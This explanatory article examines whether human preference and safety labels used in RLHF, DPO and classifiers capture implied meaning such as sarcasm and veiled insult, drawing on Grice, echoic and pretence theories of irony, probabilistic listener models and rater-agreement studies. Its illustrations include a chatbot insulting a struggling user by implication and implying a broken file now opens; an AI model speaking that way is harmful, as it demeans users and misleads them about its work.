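# Whether human feedback can teach models what speakers mean rather than what they say

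## What is implied meaning, and how does human feedback train a model?

Implied meaning is what a speaker intends to convey beyond, or instead of, what the words literally mean. In language model training, human feedback consists of people's judgements about text, such as which of two answers is better or whether a passage is harmful. Developers use these judgements to train chatbots and the filters that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. Both kinds of judgement depend on how the person understood the text. If someone takes an ironic remark literally and labels it accordingly, any model trained on that label can learn the same misreading.

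Suppose a user asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet that will not open. The chatbot sends back a file with the same fault, and the user writes, "Great, thanks, very helpful." The chatbot could reply with a cheerful "You're welcome!", or it could apologise, ask for the error message and try the repair again. The cheerful reply fits a literal reading, in which an utterance conveys only what its words conventionally say. But the user almost certainly meant the message as a complaint, and the apology responds to that meaning.

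A reader can't choose between these readings from the user's four words alone. If the file had opened, the same message would have been ordinary thanks, and a user who had not yet tried the file might send it sincerely. The reader has to know what happened before the message and assume that the user knows it too.

### What is said and what is meant

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave this distinction its standard form. He tied what a speaker "says" closely to the conventional meaning of the words, and coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In one of his examples, a stranded driver tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the driver infers both because the remark would otherwise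 be irrelevant.

Grice explained the driver's conclusion by a cooperative principle, that people in a conversation normally contribute what its shared purpose calls for at that moment. Under it he grouped more specific maxims, that speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs, avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. The hearer notes what the speaker said, sees no sign that he has stopped cooperating, and infers that he could only be cooperating if he also thought some further thing. The hearer also reasons that the speaker knows this can be worked out and does nothing to prevent it, and concludes that the speaker has implicated the further thing. To reason this way, the hearer must know the meaning of the words, the context, and some background facts, and must assume that both parties share this knowledge.

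The spreadsheet case works in a similar way. Sincere praise for a file that still will not open would break the maxim against saying what one believes false, and the breach is too obvious to be an attempt to deceive, so the reader looks for another point. (Grice explained irony along these lines, though later theorists dispute that account.)

An implicature is also easier to withdraw than a statement. The passer-by could add "but it's closed today" without contradicting himself. And what a speaker says can be true while what he implicates is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies that she has to work. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she may have misled Alan, but she has not lied to him.

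Wilson and Sperber, in *Relevance Theory*, argue that hearers don't need a cooperative principle, because people habitually look for relevance and even a deceitful speaker wants the audience to find an utterance worth attending to. They do keep Grice's central idea that understanding is inference. On their account, the decoded words are one piece of evidence about what the speaker meant, and the hearer's best conclusion from that evidence may still be wrong. This matters more for feedback than the disagreement over principles does. If meaning has to be inferred rather than simply decoded from the words, a careful rater (a person who labels texts or compares model answers) who lacks the context can still get it wrong.

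### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes the pretrained model as one that continues a text rather than answering it. Given the user's sarcastic thanks, such a model might well produce the next post in an imaginary support forum.

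Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for many later projects. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for the supervised stage, which used roughly 13,000 prompts. The project produced InstructGPT, a version of the earlier model GPT-3 that could follow instructions.

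Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to compare them, so the next step is to collect preference labels, which record which of two model answers a rater judged better. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Other projects ask raters to compare two answers on a scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties, and notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice of one answer over the other before training.

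That reduction discards the reasons for a rater's choice. In the spreadsheet case, one rater may prefer the apology because he saw the sarcasm. Another who missed it may prefer the apology because it is longer or offers more help. Both choices produce the same label. The model learns how raters read the user's message only indirectly, from many such choices, and only if the choices that depend on seeing the irony outnumber the ones that push the other way. Lambert lists several habits that compete with the rater's reading of the message, including a bias that gives too much weight to the opening of an answer.

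Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to score answers in their place. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on preference labels to give the preferred answer a higher number than the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the preferences of raters whose labels were not used in training. They split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models picked the preferred answer 69.6 per cent of the time for the held-out raters, against 72.4 per cent for raters whose labels they had trained on.

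In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text like the text it learned from. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the InstructGPT project, its last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. If the reward model has learned to score "You're welcome!" above the apology, nobody at this stage checks for that error before the chat model is trained on it.

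*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair, direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. These relative probabilities serve as the reward. Pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order count for more. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. DPO removes one model from the process, and with it one place where meaning can be lost, but it uses the same labels, so if raters took the sarcasm literally, the chat model is still trained on their mistake.

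The term "preference training" covers both routes, and current models use it alongside other methods. Developers increasingly use automatic checks where a program can verify the result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used automatic correctness checks throughout, so that stage needed no reward model. A program can check whether the spreadsheet opens, but no comparable check exists for whether the user was being sarcastic. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, keeps a reward model for open-ended qualities of this sort.

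Lambert notes that the public does not know how much of the preference data behind the newest chatbots comes from people and how much from other AI models. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers gathered it. Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one 2026 model.

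Who the raters are also matters, because people rely on shared background to infer implied meaning. A rater who does not share a user's dialect or sense of humour has less basis for inferring what the user means. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow pool of raters and almost entirely English data among the limitations of the InstructGPT work.

### Safety labels and classifiers

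Raters also produce safety labels by judging whether a text or answer is harmful. They judge each text against a criterion, often with only yes or no as options, rather than comparing two answers as they do for preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors whether an answer contained violent or sexual content, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it gave harmful advice, among other things. Earlier in the project they had asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They point out that the same toxic sentence could do damage in a public chatbot and be useful to someone building a detector for toxic language.

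The narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, and they depend more on what the text explicitly says. Whether a text "contains violent content" depends mostly on its words and topics. Judging whether it "denigrates a protected class" can still require inference, since a speaker can denigrate people without using an abusive term.

A safety classifier is a model trained to predict such labels. Developers give it texts with the raters' labels and adjust it until its output, usually a probability of harm, matches those labels as closely as possible. They then set a threshold above which the system blocks the text or removes it from a dataset. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists model-based classifiers among the tools the company may use to screen illegal material out of training data.

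A classifier of this kind judges text but doesn't generate it, so its errors are weak evidence of how well a chat model understands irony. Similarly, even if a rater recognizes sarcasm well, a reward model trained on the rater's labels may not learn to.

### Three places where meaning can hide

In the spreadsheet exchange, the implied meaning is in the user's message, and a rater has to infer it before comparing the replies. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to do their best to infer what the user intended and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that the contractors could misjudge what a user wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves. The instruction to skip unclear prompts may also remove some of the hardest cases from the data.

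The model's answer can also carry implied meaning. If the chatbot replies, "I have saved the spreadsheet in the newer format," it suggests that the file now opens. The sentence may be true even if the file does not open, so a rater who checks only whether it is true will find no error. If the chatbot tells a user who has asked for help three times, "Perhaps a colleague could explain it to you slowly," that is a veiled insult, an attack made by implication and without openly abusive words. A rater filling in a list of safety questions could easily answer "no" to every one.

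Users give feedback by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, writing comments, and reacting in their next message, and anything they write can be ironic. A user who writes "Great, thanks, very helpful" after receiving a broken file needs a reply, but is also judging the previous answer. If a developer's software counted thanks as approval, it would credit the chatbot for the broken file. OpenAI states that, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, it may use individuals' interactions with ChatGPT to train models including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic (2026) reports that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. Neither company explains in these statements how it would turn an ironic remark into a training signal.

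Even when paid raters choose an answer, they may not think it is good. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. Sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers usually check labels by having several people judge the same items and counting how often they agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Percentages like this flatter the raters, because two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

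$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can fall below 0.

Take two raters who each read 100 messages of thanks and mark them as ironic or sincere:

| | Rater B: ironic | Rater B: sincere | Total |
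|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: ironic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A: sincere | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 messages, so $p_o = 0.80$. Each calls 20 per cent of the messages ironic, so by chance both would say "ironic" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of them and "sincere" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes $p_e = 0.68$. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Most of the agreement comes from plain thanks that nobody would mistake for irony. The raters agree on 10 of the 30 messages that at least one of them found ironic.

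Correcting for chance also lowers the InstructGPT figure. If the raters had only two options and chose each about half the time, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and 72.6 per cent agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

Neither number measures whether the raters were right about what the writer meant. Suppose two other raters pick out the same 10 messages as ironic and call the other 90 sincere, so their kappa is 1. If the writers meant 30 of the messages ironically, including those 10, both raters have missed the same 20. A reward model or classifier that learns from their labels will treat those 20 as sincere, and another rater with the same habits will confirm the labels. To find the error, a researcher needs evidence from outside the raters' judgements, most directly the writer's own account of what the message meant.

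## How do listeners work out irony, echo and veiled insult?

Irony is saying something while distancing oneself from it, and sarcasm is irony that criticises someone. Suppose Ben promises Ann sunshine for a picnic, they arrive in a downpour, and Ann says, "What lovely weather." Ben understands that she isn't praising the weather. Philosophers and psychologists have three main explanations of how, which differ on what Ben has to know. A rater who labels Ann's remark would have to know the same things.

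### Saying the opposite

On Grice's account, Ben reasons as the reader of the sarcastic thanks did. He sees that Ann's praise is too obviously false to be a deception, so she must have another point, and the closest candidate is the opposite of what she said. Ann flouts the maxim of truthfulness, meaning that she breaks it openly and expects Ben to notice, and she thereby implicates that the weather is terrible.

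Ben needs only the literal meaning, the facts and the assumption that Ann is cooperating. But much irony doesn't fit this pattern, as *Pretence and Echo* (Popa-Wyatt, 2014) shows with cases from earlier writers. A passenger asks a nervous driver who always keeps the tank full, "Do you think we should stop for petrol?" A question isn't true or false, so it has no opposite to convey. A customer complains that a bank clerk "helpfully shut the door in my face", which is accurate except for the word "helpfully". A guest remarks that a hotel room costing a thousand dollars a night comes with half a bottle of Australian champagne. The remark is true, and the irony is aimed at the suggestion that the room is good value.

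The theory also has an internal problem. In Grice's usage, saying something requires meaning it, and Ann doesn't mean that the weather is lovely. If she hasn't said it, she hasn't broken the maxim, and Ben has no violation from which to infer what she means. Grice answered that an ironic speaker only "makes as if to say" something.

Grice himself found another gap in his account. In his example, two people walk past a car with a shattered window, and one says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact." The other is baffled, so the speaker explains that he was ironically drawing attention to the broken window. His remark was obviously false and he meant the opposite, yet nobody would hear it as irony. Grice concluded that an ironic remark must also express a critical or hostile attitude, such as contempt or indignation.

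### Echoing someone's thought

Sperber and Wilson based their explanation on the distinction between use and mention. Using a word means saying something with it, while mentioning it means referring to the word itself. "Rain is wet" uses the word "rain", while "'Rain' has four letters" mentions it. People can similarly mention what someone else said or thought, and in conversation they often do so without a spoken equivalent of quotation marks. A listener who mistakes a mention for a use gets the speaker's opinion wrong. A safety classifier makes the same error when it flags someone for quoting an insult.

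*Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (Sperber and Wilson, 1981) treats irony as a kind of echoic mention. Ann is repeating Ben's promise of sunshine to show how foolish it now looks, not describing the weather. Echoic use is the general term for repeating or alluding to a thought attributed to someone in order to show an attitude to it.

Sperber and Wilson later loosened the idea of mention, because an ironist rarely reproduces the original thought exactly. The remark only has to resemble that thought in content, and the more implications the two share, the closer the resemblance. *Écho et feintise* (Currie, 2008) sets out the resulting definition as a series of narrowing categories. Some utterances represent another thought or utterance rather than a state of the world. Some of these attribute the thought to somebody, and echoic utterances also show the speaker's attitude to it. If A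 says "Let's have dinner" and B answers "Yes, let's have dinner", B echoes A with approval. If A proposes giving away all their money and B answers "Yes, let's give away all our money", B is probably being ironic, echoing A with scorn.

Wilson used this theory to explain the broken window example differently. According to Popa-Wyatt's account of the argument, the remark fails as irony because nobody has claimed that cars in the street have intact windows. Suppose instead that one of the two people had complained that the street was becoming a dump for broken-down cars, and the other had assured her that it was not. If she now points to the shattered window and makes the same remark, it is ironic, and her companion is its target.

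The echoed thought need not have been spoken. Sperber and Wilson, in *Irony and relevance*, argue that speakers can always echo general norms and universal desires, such as the desire for good weather. Ann's remark would therefore work even if Ben had promised nothing. When a thought runs against those norms, listeners must be able to attribute it to someone. If John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, Mary can say "John was certainly knocked out early" to friends who had expected or hoped for that, but the irony would fail if nobody had. On a sunny day, "What terrible weather" is ironic only if someone had been expecting rain. Sperber and Wilson take this to explain why people often use apparent praise to blame but seldom do the reverse. If listeners had a rule for reversing meanings, it ought to work equally well in both directions.

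*Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* (Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber, 1984) compared the two accounts experimentally. Readers saw short anecdotes that ended in a remark meant ironically. Every remark met the traditional criterion, that the speaker means the opposite of the words. Some versions of an anecdote contained an earlier statement or thought for the remark to echo, and others left it out. Readers were more likely to perceive irony when there was something to echo. On the traditional account, the echo should make no difference, because the final remark is just as false either way.

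That is good evidence that an obvious falsehood is often not enough to convey irony. It is weaker evidence that irony consists of echoing, because an earlier prediction also sharpens the contrast with what happened, and a Gricean listener could use that contrast. Later experiments gave mixed results. *The effects of speaker's mention on understanding of ironies* (Nishitani, 1996) reports three experiments. In two of them, readers found positive remarks sarcastic whether or not the speaker was mentioning an earlier thought. Sperber and Wilson can accept this, because they hold that positive norms are always available to echo.

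Cao, Zhou and Zhang (2024), in *Uncovering echoic mechanisms in verbal irony comprehension*, tested ironic criticism and ironic praise in Mandarin. In one story, two colleagues go to a café to read, and one remarks on how quiet or noisy it is. Thirty students rated such remarks for irony. They found ironic criticism, such as "The café is so quiet" said in a packed café, about equally ironic whether the story had earlier mentioned a hope of quiet or a worry about crowds. Ironic praise, such as "The café is so noisy" said in a nearly empty one, scored higher when it echoed an earlier worry, with an average of 5.16 against 4.85. Echoic theory predicts this asymmetry, though the difference is small. But in a separate reading test, an echo made readers faster with ironic criticism and slower with ironic praise. The slower reading fits the theory poorly, since listeners should need an echo most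 with ironic praise.

### Pretending to mean it

Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, offered a rival explanation that built on Grice's "making as if to say". They argued that Ann pretends to be someone foolish enough to praise this weather, speaking to someone ignorant enough to agree. She expects Ben to recognise the pretence and, through it, her attitude towards the pretended speaker, the pretended audience and the remark.

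One of their arguments used Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that the poor of Ireland sell their children as food for the rich. Nobody held that view, so it is hard to see whose thought Swift could be echoing, but he is clearly pretending to hold it himself.

Sperber replied with an example in which the ironic speaker seems to have no one to imitate. Bill likes to say, "I am a very patient person." He loses his temper, and Judy says, "Bill is such a patient person." She can't be pretending to be Bill, because Bill wouldn't put it that way. Currie answered that Judy only has to pretend to see things from a point of view that makes Bill look patient, and doesn't have to imitate any particular speaker.

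Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, argued that standard cases of irony require echo but not pretence, but allowed that some less central cases depend on pretence. In one example from Popa-Wyatt's discussion of Wilson's arguments, Peter loses a tennis match and says, "I almost won." Mary remarks, "He almost won, he thinks." Mary openly reports what Peter thinks and is clearly scornful, but she doesn't seem to be pretending anything. Wilson also objected that pretence reproduces how people behave, while irony usually targets what they think. Popa-Wyatt answers that a speaker can pretend to hold a view without imitating anyone's manner.

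In Currie's main counterexample to the echoic theory, a different Mary, the gentlest person imaginable, has to chair a meeting and says as she comes forward, "Heads are about to roll." Nobody has predicted or hoped that she would be ruthless, and there is no norm that people who chair meetings should be. The remark still works as irony, although Sperber and Wilson's own reasoning about the tennis player implies that it shouldn't.

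Currie also argues that norms are the wrong kind of thing to echo. The bank customer who says "helpfully" is supposed to be distancing himself from the thought he echoes, but he surely agrees that people should be helpful. Sperber and Wilson partially answer this by saying that a speaker can echo a norm as applied to a particular case. The customer has nothing against helpfulness and is mocking the idea that this clerk showed any. This explains the bank example but not Mary's, where there is no norm to apply.

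Popa-Wyatt combines the two theories. The speaker pretends to hold one thought and thereby echoes a similar thought that someone really holds or could hold. The pretended thought is visibly defective, and its resemblance to the echoed thought transfers the mockery to the real target. At the picnic, Ann's pretended delight echoes Ben's confidence. In Mary's case, the pretended massacre echoes the thought of a tyrannical chair in some cut-throat business. This accounts for the example, but if a speaker can echo a thought that nobody has had, almost any remark has something to echo, and the echo no longer explains why the broken-window remark fails. Popa-Wyatt makes a similar complaint against the echoic theory. For labelling, the proposal is most useful because it separates the view a speaker displays from the view she attacks, since a rater can recognise the first and still misidentify the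 second.

### Putting probabilities on a reading

The Rational Speech Act model, or RSA, turns reasoning of Grice's kind into arithmetic. Frank and Goodman introduced it in 2012, and Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, extended it to irony. The original model has three steps. Write $u$ for the utterance, $m$ for a possible meaning and $c$ for the context:

$$P_{L_0}(m \mid c,u) \propto \mathbb{1}_{m \in [\![u]\!]}\; P(m \mid c)$$

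$$P_{S_1}(u \mid c,m) \propto P_{L_0}(m \mid c,u)^{\alpha}\; P(u \mid c)$$

$$P_{L_1}(m \mid c,u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid c,m)\; P(m \mid c)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The literal listener $L_0$ discards every meaning the words don't fit ($\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a meaning that fits and 0 for any other) and weights the rest by how likely they were beforehand. The speaker $S_1$ favours words that would lead this literal listener to the intended meaning, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ works backwards from the words to the meaning the speaker probably intended.

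The model does well with implicatures that narrow down what the words mean. Suppose a user says, "Some of the formulas work," and beforehand it was equally likely that all of them work or only some do. Literally, "some" fits both cases, so $L_0$ gives each a probability of 0.5. Assume that $\alpha$ is 1 and the user can choose freely between "some" and "all". If all the formulas work, "all" is twice as informative as "some", so the user says "some" only a third of the time. If only some work, the user always says "some". Weighing 1 against 1/3, the pragmatic listener gives a probability of 0.75 that not all the formulas work.

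In the picnic example, suppose Ann can mean that the weather is lovely or that it is terrible, and has one remark to match each. Ben can see the rain, so before Ann speaks he gives "terrible" a probability of 0.99. Ann then says "lovely". That word doesn't literally fit terrible weather, so $L_0$ gives that meaning 0, and a speaker who wants to convey that the weather is terrible never says "lovely". For $L_1$, the weight of "terrible" is therefore 0 × 0.99 = 0, and the weight of "lovely" is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. After rescaling, Ben is certain that Ann means the weather is lovely. Moving the 0.99 closer to 1 doesn't help, because it is still multiplied by 0. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove in general that basic RSA never gives any probability to a meaning outside the literal ones.

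Earlier researchers repaired the model by adding the speaker's feelings, such as annoyance or joy, as something for the listener to infer. That requires a suitable list of feelings for each setting. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues add a variable $r$ for the speaker's rhetorical strategy instead, which can be literal speech, irony, exaggeration and so on. They replace the yes-or-no test of literal fit with a function $f_r$ that takes values between 0 and 1 and differs for each strategy:

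$$P_{L_0}(m \mid c,u,r) \propto f_r(c,m,u)\; P(m \mid c)$$

The speaker and the pragmatic listener then reason as before, once for each strategy. Finally the listener averages over the strategies, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P_{L_1}(m \mid c,u) = \sum_{r} P_{L_1}(m \mid c,u,r)\; P(r \mid c,u)$$

Under the literal strategy, "lovely" still means lovely. Under irony, $f_r$ is 1 for "terrible" and 0 for "lovely", so the same remark means that the weather is terrible. If Ben thinks it 90 per cent likely that Ann is being ironic, the probability of "terrible" is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If he thinks irony only 20 per cent likely, it is 0.2. With two meanings, this probability equals Ben's estimate of how likely Ann is to be ironic, and the theory provides no method for making that estimate.

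In a test on remarks about pictures of the weather, this model's interpretations were slightly closer to people's than those of a model based on feelings, with an average error of 0.123 against 0.128. But people had also supplied the probabilities of irony, so the model did not have to do the hardest part itself. On remarks about prices, such as a claim that an electric kettle costs 1,001 dollars, the researchers treated all strategies as equally likely, and the older model did slightly better.

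The researchers then had language models supply the probabilities. In one scenario, a teacher says of a new pupil with poor entrance results, "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, gave a probability of 0.99 to the reading that the pupil is smart. The full test had 25 ironic scenarios and 25 sincere ones, each with four possible meanings. Without the strategy variable, the model gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48 on the ironic scenarios and 0.95 on the sincere ones. Adding the variable raised the figure for irony above 0.8, but in the best overall version the figure for sincere remarks fell to 0.77. The model now overestimated irony, giving literal speech an average probability of only 0.55 on sincere remarks.

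The recursive reasoning about speakers and listeners contributed little. In the best version, the literal listener scored 0.85 over all 50 scenarios and the pragmatic listener scored 0.84. When the researchers removed the model's prior expectations about what someone would want to convey in each situation, the pragmatic listener's score fell to 0.51. They attribute part of the problem to the alternative remarks that a second model had generated for the speaker to choose from. Many were plain paraphrases of the intended meaning, such as a statement that the pupil's scores were well below average, so they did little to narrow the interpretation. The models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best chatbots of 2026 read irony. The trade-off is more general, because any reader who expects irony more often will also find it in more sincere remarks.

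### Insults that leave room for denial

Ann wants Ben to notice her irony and has no reason to deny it afterwards, but a person who makes a veiled insult often wants the target to understand it while still being able to deny it. Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, analyses this as insinuation, in which the speaker says something with an innocuous message to convey a risky one. If challenged about the risky message, the speaker claims to have been "just saying" the innocuous one. Henry II supposedly asked, "Will no one rid me of this meddlesome priest?", and denied any intention to incite murder after his knights had killed Thomas Becket.

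When a chatbot tells a struggling user, "Perhaps a colleague could explain it to you slowly," the sentence has two messages. The innocuous one is a suggestion about where to find help, and the risky one is that the user is slow. A person who wrote the same sentence could insist they meant only the suggestion.

Sarcasm gives a speaker even more room to deny what they meant. In one of Camp's examples, someone asks a guest who has conspicuously eaten too much, "How about another small slice of pizza?" The speaker can deny both rebuking the guest and making a real offer. People also claim to have been sarcastic when they weren't. Camp describes how Donald Trump called Barack Obama the founder of ISIS, declined an invitation to soften the claim, and then said he had been sarcastic when critics attacked it as false.

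Such denials can work even when everybody knows what the speaker meant. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains their value with the example of a driver who hints at a bribe to a traffic officer. A dishonest officer takes the hint and lets the driver go. An honest one writes the ticket but can't prove attempted bribery, because the hint is weak evidence and the driver can deny having offered anything.

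In other cases the evidence is strong and social rules protect the speaker. MIT News describes what the philosopher Sam Berstler calls "two-tracking", in which members of a group keep their official dealings courteous while expressing resentment on a second, informal track. In Berstler's office example, Linda is angry with Brad for disclosing company secrets, but accusing him openly would start more conflict than she is willing to accept. *Gricean insinuation and the fake one-way mirror effect* similarly describes insinuation as partly overt and partly covert communication. This departs from Grice's account, in which speakers want listeners to recognise their intentions openly.

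A dogwhistle is a remark in which some listeners hear a coded message, while the rest hear nothing unusual and have no reason to object. Camp discusses a borderline case from 2016, in which Trump said, correctly, that Russia had taken Crimea during the administration of "Barack Hussein Obama". The stress on the middle name suggested, to listeners with the right associations, that Obama had been soft on Russia out of sympathy with Islamists.

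Checking raters' interpretations against the writer's own account is less reliable when the writer may want to deny the meaning. Someone who complains sarcastically about a broken spreadsheet has little reason to lie about what they meant, but someone who writes a veiled insult has an obvious one. Camp holds that responsibility for an indirect message depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take it in that context, whatever the speaker later claims. This standard is more workable for safety labels than the writer's testimony, but it requires raters to know the context and which hearers the speaker had in mind.

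### What a rater would have to know

Suppose Ann posts "What lovely weather" online and a rater has to decide whether the post is sarcastic. On Grice's account, the rater is missing the fact that it was raining, which a photograph or one earlier message could supply. Not hearing Ann's voice matters less. Deliens, Antoniou and colleagues (2017) found that people can tell an ironic tone or facial expression from a sincere one, but that both are considerably less reliable cues to irony than a clash between the remark and its context.

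On the echoic account, the rater also has to know whose thought Ann is echoing, because the label can depend on it. If she is echoing Ben's promise, the post criticises Ben and is therefore sarcasm. If she is echoing everybody's hope for a dry weekend, it is a good-humoured grumble with no victim. It rains in both cases, so a rater who knows only about the weather can't tell them apart.

In Clark and Gerrig's account, the rater has to recognise that Ann is playing a part, what she thinks of the character she plays, and who she expects to see through it. Her friends may know that she hates picnics, but a stranger who finds the post may take it as sincere. A rater who applies (RSA)² needs to estimate how likely Ann is to be ironic in this setting, and her earlier posts would be better evidence of that than the sentence itself.

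To recognize a veiled insult, a rater needs to know what its target knows. When a chatbot says it will explain something "slowly", the word is cruel if the user has just mentioned being teased at work for being slow, but considerate if the user asked for a slower explanation. A rater who sees only the chatbot's answer cannot tell which it is.

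## Do raters recognise the sarcasm that writers intended?

In the few studies that can check, raters recognise most of the sarcasm that writers intended, but they also see sarcasm in many sincere texts. Checking requires two labels for each text, one from the writer for intended sarcasm and one from readers for perceived sarcasm. Labels from outside raters record only perceived sarcasm.

### Asking the writers

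In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) collected both kinds of label. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones from their own past posts. Each writer had to explain in full sentences why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic, then rephrase it to convey the same message without sarcasm. This made it harder to pass off an ordinary tweet as sarcastic just to complete the survey. The researchers also rejected tweets less than 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey.

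In one tweet, the writer thanked someone "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". According to the explanation, the person signing the books had accused the writer of lying about a trip to Singapore straight afterwards. In the non-sarcastic version, the writer offered proof of the trip and complained of being embarrassed in front of a large audience. A stranger reading the tweet has no way of knowing about the quarrel.

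A linguist compared each sarcastic tweet with its explanation and discarded those whose explanations were unclear or unconvincing. After this and the other checks, 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets remained, along with 3,707 non-sarcastic ones. The linguist classed only 324 of the 777 as contradicting the facts to criticise someone. The rest included ironic remarks with no obvious target, satire, exaggeration and rhetorical questions, so "sarcasm" in this dataset covers most kinds of irony.

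Oprea and Magdy then collected three raters' labels for each tweet in a test set and took the majority verdict. They chose raters who all had the same gender and country, because earlier studies had found that both affect what people count as sarcasm. The results were as follows:

| | Raters: sarcastic | Raters: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Writer: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
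| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

Recall is the share of the intended sarcasm that the raters found, which is 61 out of 87, or 70 per cent. Precision is the share of the raters' "sarcastic" labels that matched the writer's, which is 61 out of 111, or 55 per cent. The F-score combines the two and is low if either is low:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.550 \times 0.701}{0.550 + 0.701} = 0.616$$

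Simple accuracy overstates how well the raters recognised sarcasm. They matched the writers on 383 of the 459 tweets, or 83 per cent, but labelling every tweet sincere would have matched on 81 per cent.

The raters did not agree much with one another either, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair. Kappa between the majority verdict and the writers, calculated from the table, is higher, at about 0.51, presumably because two raters outvoted many of the mistakes that only one made. A project that collects a single label per text doesn't get this benefit.

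The precision figure also depends on how common sarcasm is. About one tweet in five in the test set was sarcastic, because the survey had asked for sarcastic tweets. If only one in twenty were sarcastic and raters behaved the same way, about 22 per cent of their "sarcastic" labels would be right.

### What raters miss

A larger test gave the same result. Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, used 1,400 English texts labelled by their writers, who had meant 200 of them sarcastically. Five native speakers judged each text. Their majority verdict had an F-score of 0.613, while individual raters scored 0.523. The majority found 161 of the 200 sarcastic texts but also called 164 sincere texts sarcastic, so slightly more than half of its "sarcastic" labels were wrong.

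The researchers sorted the sarcastic texts by what a reader needed to understand them. In 42 texts, the wording clashed with the feeling the situation implied, as in "I love failing exams", and the raters missed the sarcasm in only one of these. They missed it in 14 of the 50 texts that required knowledge of the speaker, and in 13 of the 31 that required knowledge of the world. One text they missed was "Really happy that the weather has stayed like this for the whole weekend". As with Ann's post about the lovely weather, a reader cannot judge it without knowing whether it rained. The raters also read "Well this is awesome news to wake up to!" as sarcastic, though the writer meant it sincerely.

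In another task, the raters could recognise sarcasm when they had more information. Abu Farha and colleagues showed them 200 pairs, each containing a sarcastic text and the writer's own non-sarcastic rephrasing, and asked which was sarcastic. The majority chose correctly 97 per cent of the time and individual raters 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rephrasing often supplied the missing fact. For example, "Wow the weather is practically tropical" is easy to recognise as sarcasm beside a statement that it is freezing outside. The raters also knew that one text in each pair was sarcastic, an advantage that readers of ordinary messages don't have.

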